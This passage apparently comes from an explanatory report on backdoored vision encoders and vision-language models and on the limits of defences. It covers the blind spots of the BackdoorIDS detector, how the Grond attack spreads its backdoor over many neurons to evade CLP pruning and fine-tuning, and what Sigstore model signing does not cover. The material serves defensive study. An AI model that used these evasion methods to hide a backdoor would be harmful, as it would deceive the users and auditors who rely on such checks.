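BackdoorIDS falsely flagged about 450 of 1,900 clean photographs, or 24%. With rejected images counted as failures, LLaVA's caption score fell from 85.3 to 68.7. SampDetox lowered the score by about as much, but the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. Checking an image with BackdoorIDS took 3.2 seconds, in addition to the 9.9 seconds LLaVA took to answer.

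Larger blocks may reduce the false alarms. For the patch-based BadCLIP attack, using 64 blocks instead of 256 lowered the false-alarm rate from 26% to 7%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 96% to 86%. The paper doesn't report this comparison for BadVision.

The detector failed completely on the same BadCLIP attack when JPEG quality fell below 40, so a service that compresses uploads heavily to weaken triggers could also make the detector useless.

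BackdoorIDS also relies on the trigger surviving the first few covered blocks and then failing suddenly. A very narrow trigger might fail as soon as the first block is covered, and a backdoor whose effect faded gradually might produce no jump. The paper doesn't test either case.

### Are there traces in the weights?

An attacker can make a trigger invisible and its features inconspicuous, but still has to store the backdoor in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks on classifiers against nine defences that prune or fine-tune the model.

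One of these defences, CLP, needs no images. It calculates an upper limit on how much each channel (a group of weights that computes one feature) can amplify a change in its input, then disables channels whose limit is unusually high for their layer. For example, if the limits in a layer average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the cutoff is three standard deviations above the mean, CLP disables any channel with a limit above 2.9. A faint trigger needs strong amplification to change the output, so a backdoor may depend on such channels.

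FT-SAM instead fine-tunes the model on clean images in a way that shrinks unusually large weights. The table shows how often five attacks with faint triggers succeeded after each defence. Without a defence, each attack succeeded at least 81% of the time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, CLP | CIFAR-10, FT-SAM | ImageNet subset, CLP | ImageNet subset, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
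| BppAttack | 2% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| AdvDoor | 6% | 1% | 100% | 99% |
| Narcissus | 98% | 24% | 86% | 83% |
| Grond | 88% | 80% | 94% | 95% |

For each of the 12 existing attacks, at least one of the nine defences cut the success rate on CIFAR-10 to below 60%, the threshold under which Xu and colleagues count an attack as failed. The 12 include the first four attacks in the table. Grond is the team's own attack.

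A test of why the defences worked measured how much adding the trigger changed each neuron's output. In ten attacks, a few neurons reacted far more than the rest, and disabling them removed the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. A defender can't use this test without the trigger, but the results are good evidence that the attacks left traces in the weights.

The finding is weaker for larger images. On the ImageNet subset, AdvDoor, whose trigger is an adversarial perturbation, remained above 60% against all three defences tested. That experiment also used a different type of network, so image size may not be the cause. Even on CIFAR-10, CLP had almost no effect on that type of network when the trigger was a universal perturbation.

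Grond shows that an attacker can deliberately reduce the traces. Its trigger is a universal perturbation of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10. During training, Grond repeatedly finds channels that stand out by CLP's measure and resets their weights to the layer's average, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor's success rate was 98% before any defense, and still averaged 92% after four kinds of pruning and 93% after five kinds of fine-tuning. Without the resetting step, CLP cut the success rate from 99% to 4%.

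Knowing the exact trigger didn't solve the problem either. When the researchers disabled the neurons that reacted most to Grond's trigger, accuracy on clean images also fell, because the model used the same neurons to classify those images. A model may therefore have a backdoor even if none of its weights stand out.

These tests used classifiers, so they don't show how many traces BadVision or INACTIVE leaves in an encoder. They also measured repair more than detection. A defender can apply CLP without knowing whether a backdoor exists, but low attack success right after a repair may not last, as the Poison-then-Hide experiments showed.

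### What can provenance establish?

A defender can rule out some attacks by checking where the weights came from. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual procedure. The publisher computes a hash of each model file (a short code that changes if the file changes), lists the hashes in a manifest, and digitally signs the manifest. Users can then check that they have the publisher's exact files.

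Sigstore, an open signing system, links a model's signature to the publisher's online identity and records it in a public log. Google (2023) explains that a tampered model will either fail verification or be traceable to whoever signed it. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

Suppose OpenAI signed CLIP, and an attacker retrained the encoder and republished it as the original. A user who checked for OpenAI's signature would notice the substitution. Checking only for some valid signature would not help, because the attacker could sign the altered model under another name. Checking the signature also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that the publisher planted before signing. Sigstore's *Security model* lists a compromised identity or identity provider among the cases its guarantees don't cover.

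A signature on the encoder also doesn't cover the parts a customer adds later, so it can't reveal a backdoor planted through prompt tuning.

Future signatures may cover more of a model's history. OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, plans to add information about training data and hardware to its signing format, and Google (2025) wants to extend signing to datasets. Users could then check which data a publisher claims to have used, but they would still have to find out whether the data was clean.

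Even an honest publisher who controls the whole training process can end up with a backdoored encoder if an attacker poisons some of the training data. The *DEFUSE* paper cites evidence that poisoning 0.001% of the data can be enough to implant a backdoor, which for CLIP would be 4,000 image–text pairs. Poisoning does give an attacker less control over the features than editing the weights.

A defender can compare the suspect encoder's output for an image with that of an independent reference encoder. If the two disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong. But the disagreement doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, because an ordinary adversarial perturbation can also make a clean encoder produce the wrong output.

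Agreement between the two encoders is reassuring only if they don't share a weakness. Even encoders from different companies could have been trained on the same poisoned examples if their collections of web images overlap. A digital signature can confirm that the reference encoder is the file its publisher released, but the defender still needs other reasons to trust how the publisher trained it.
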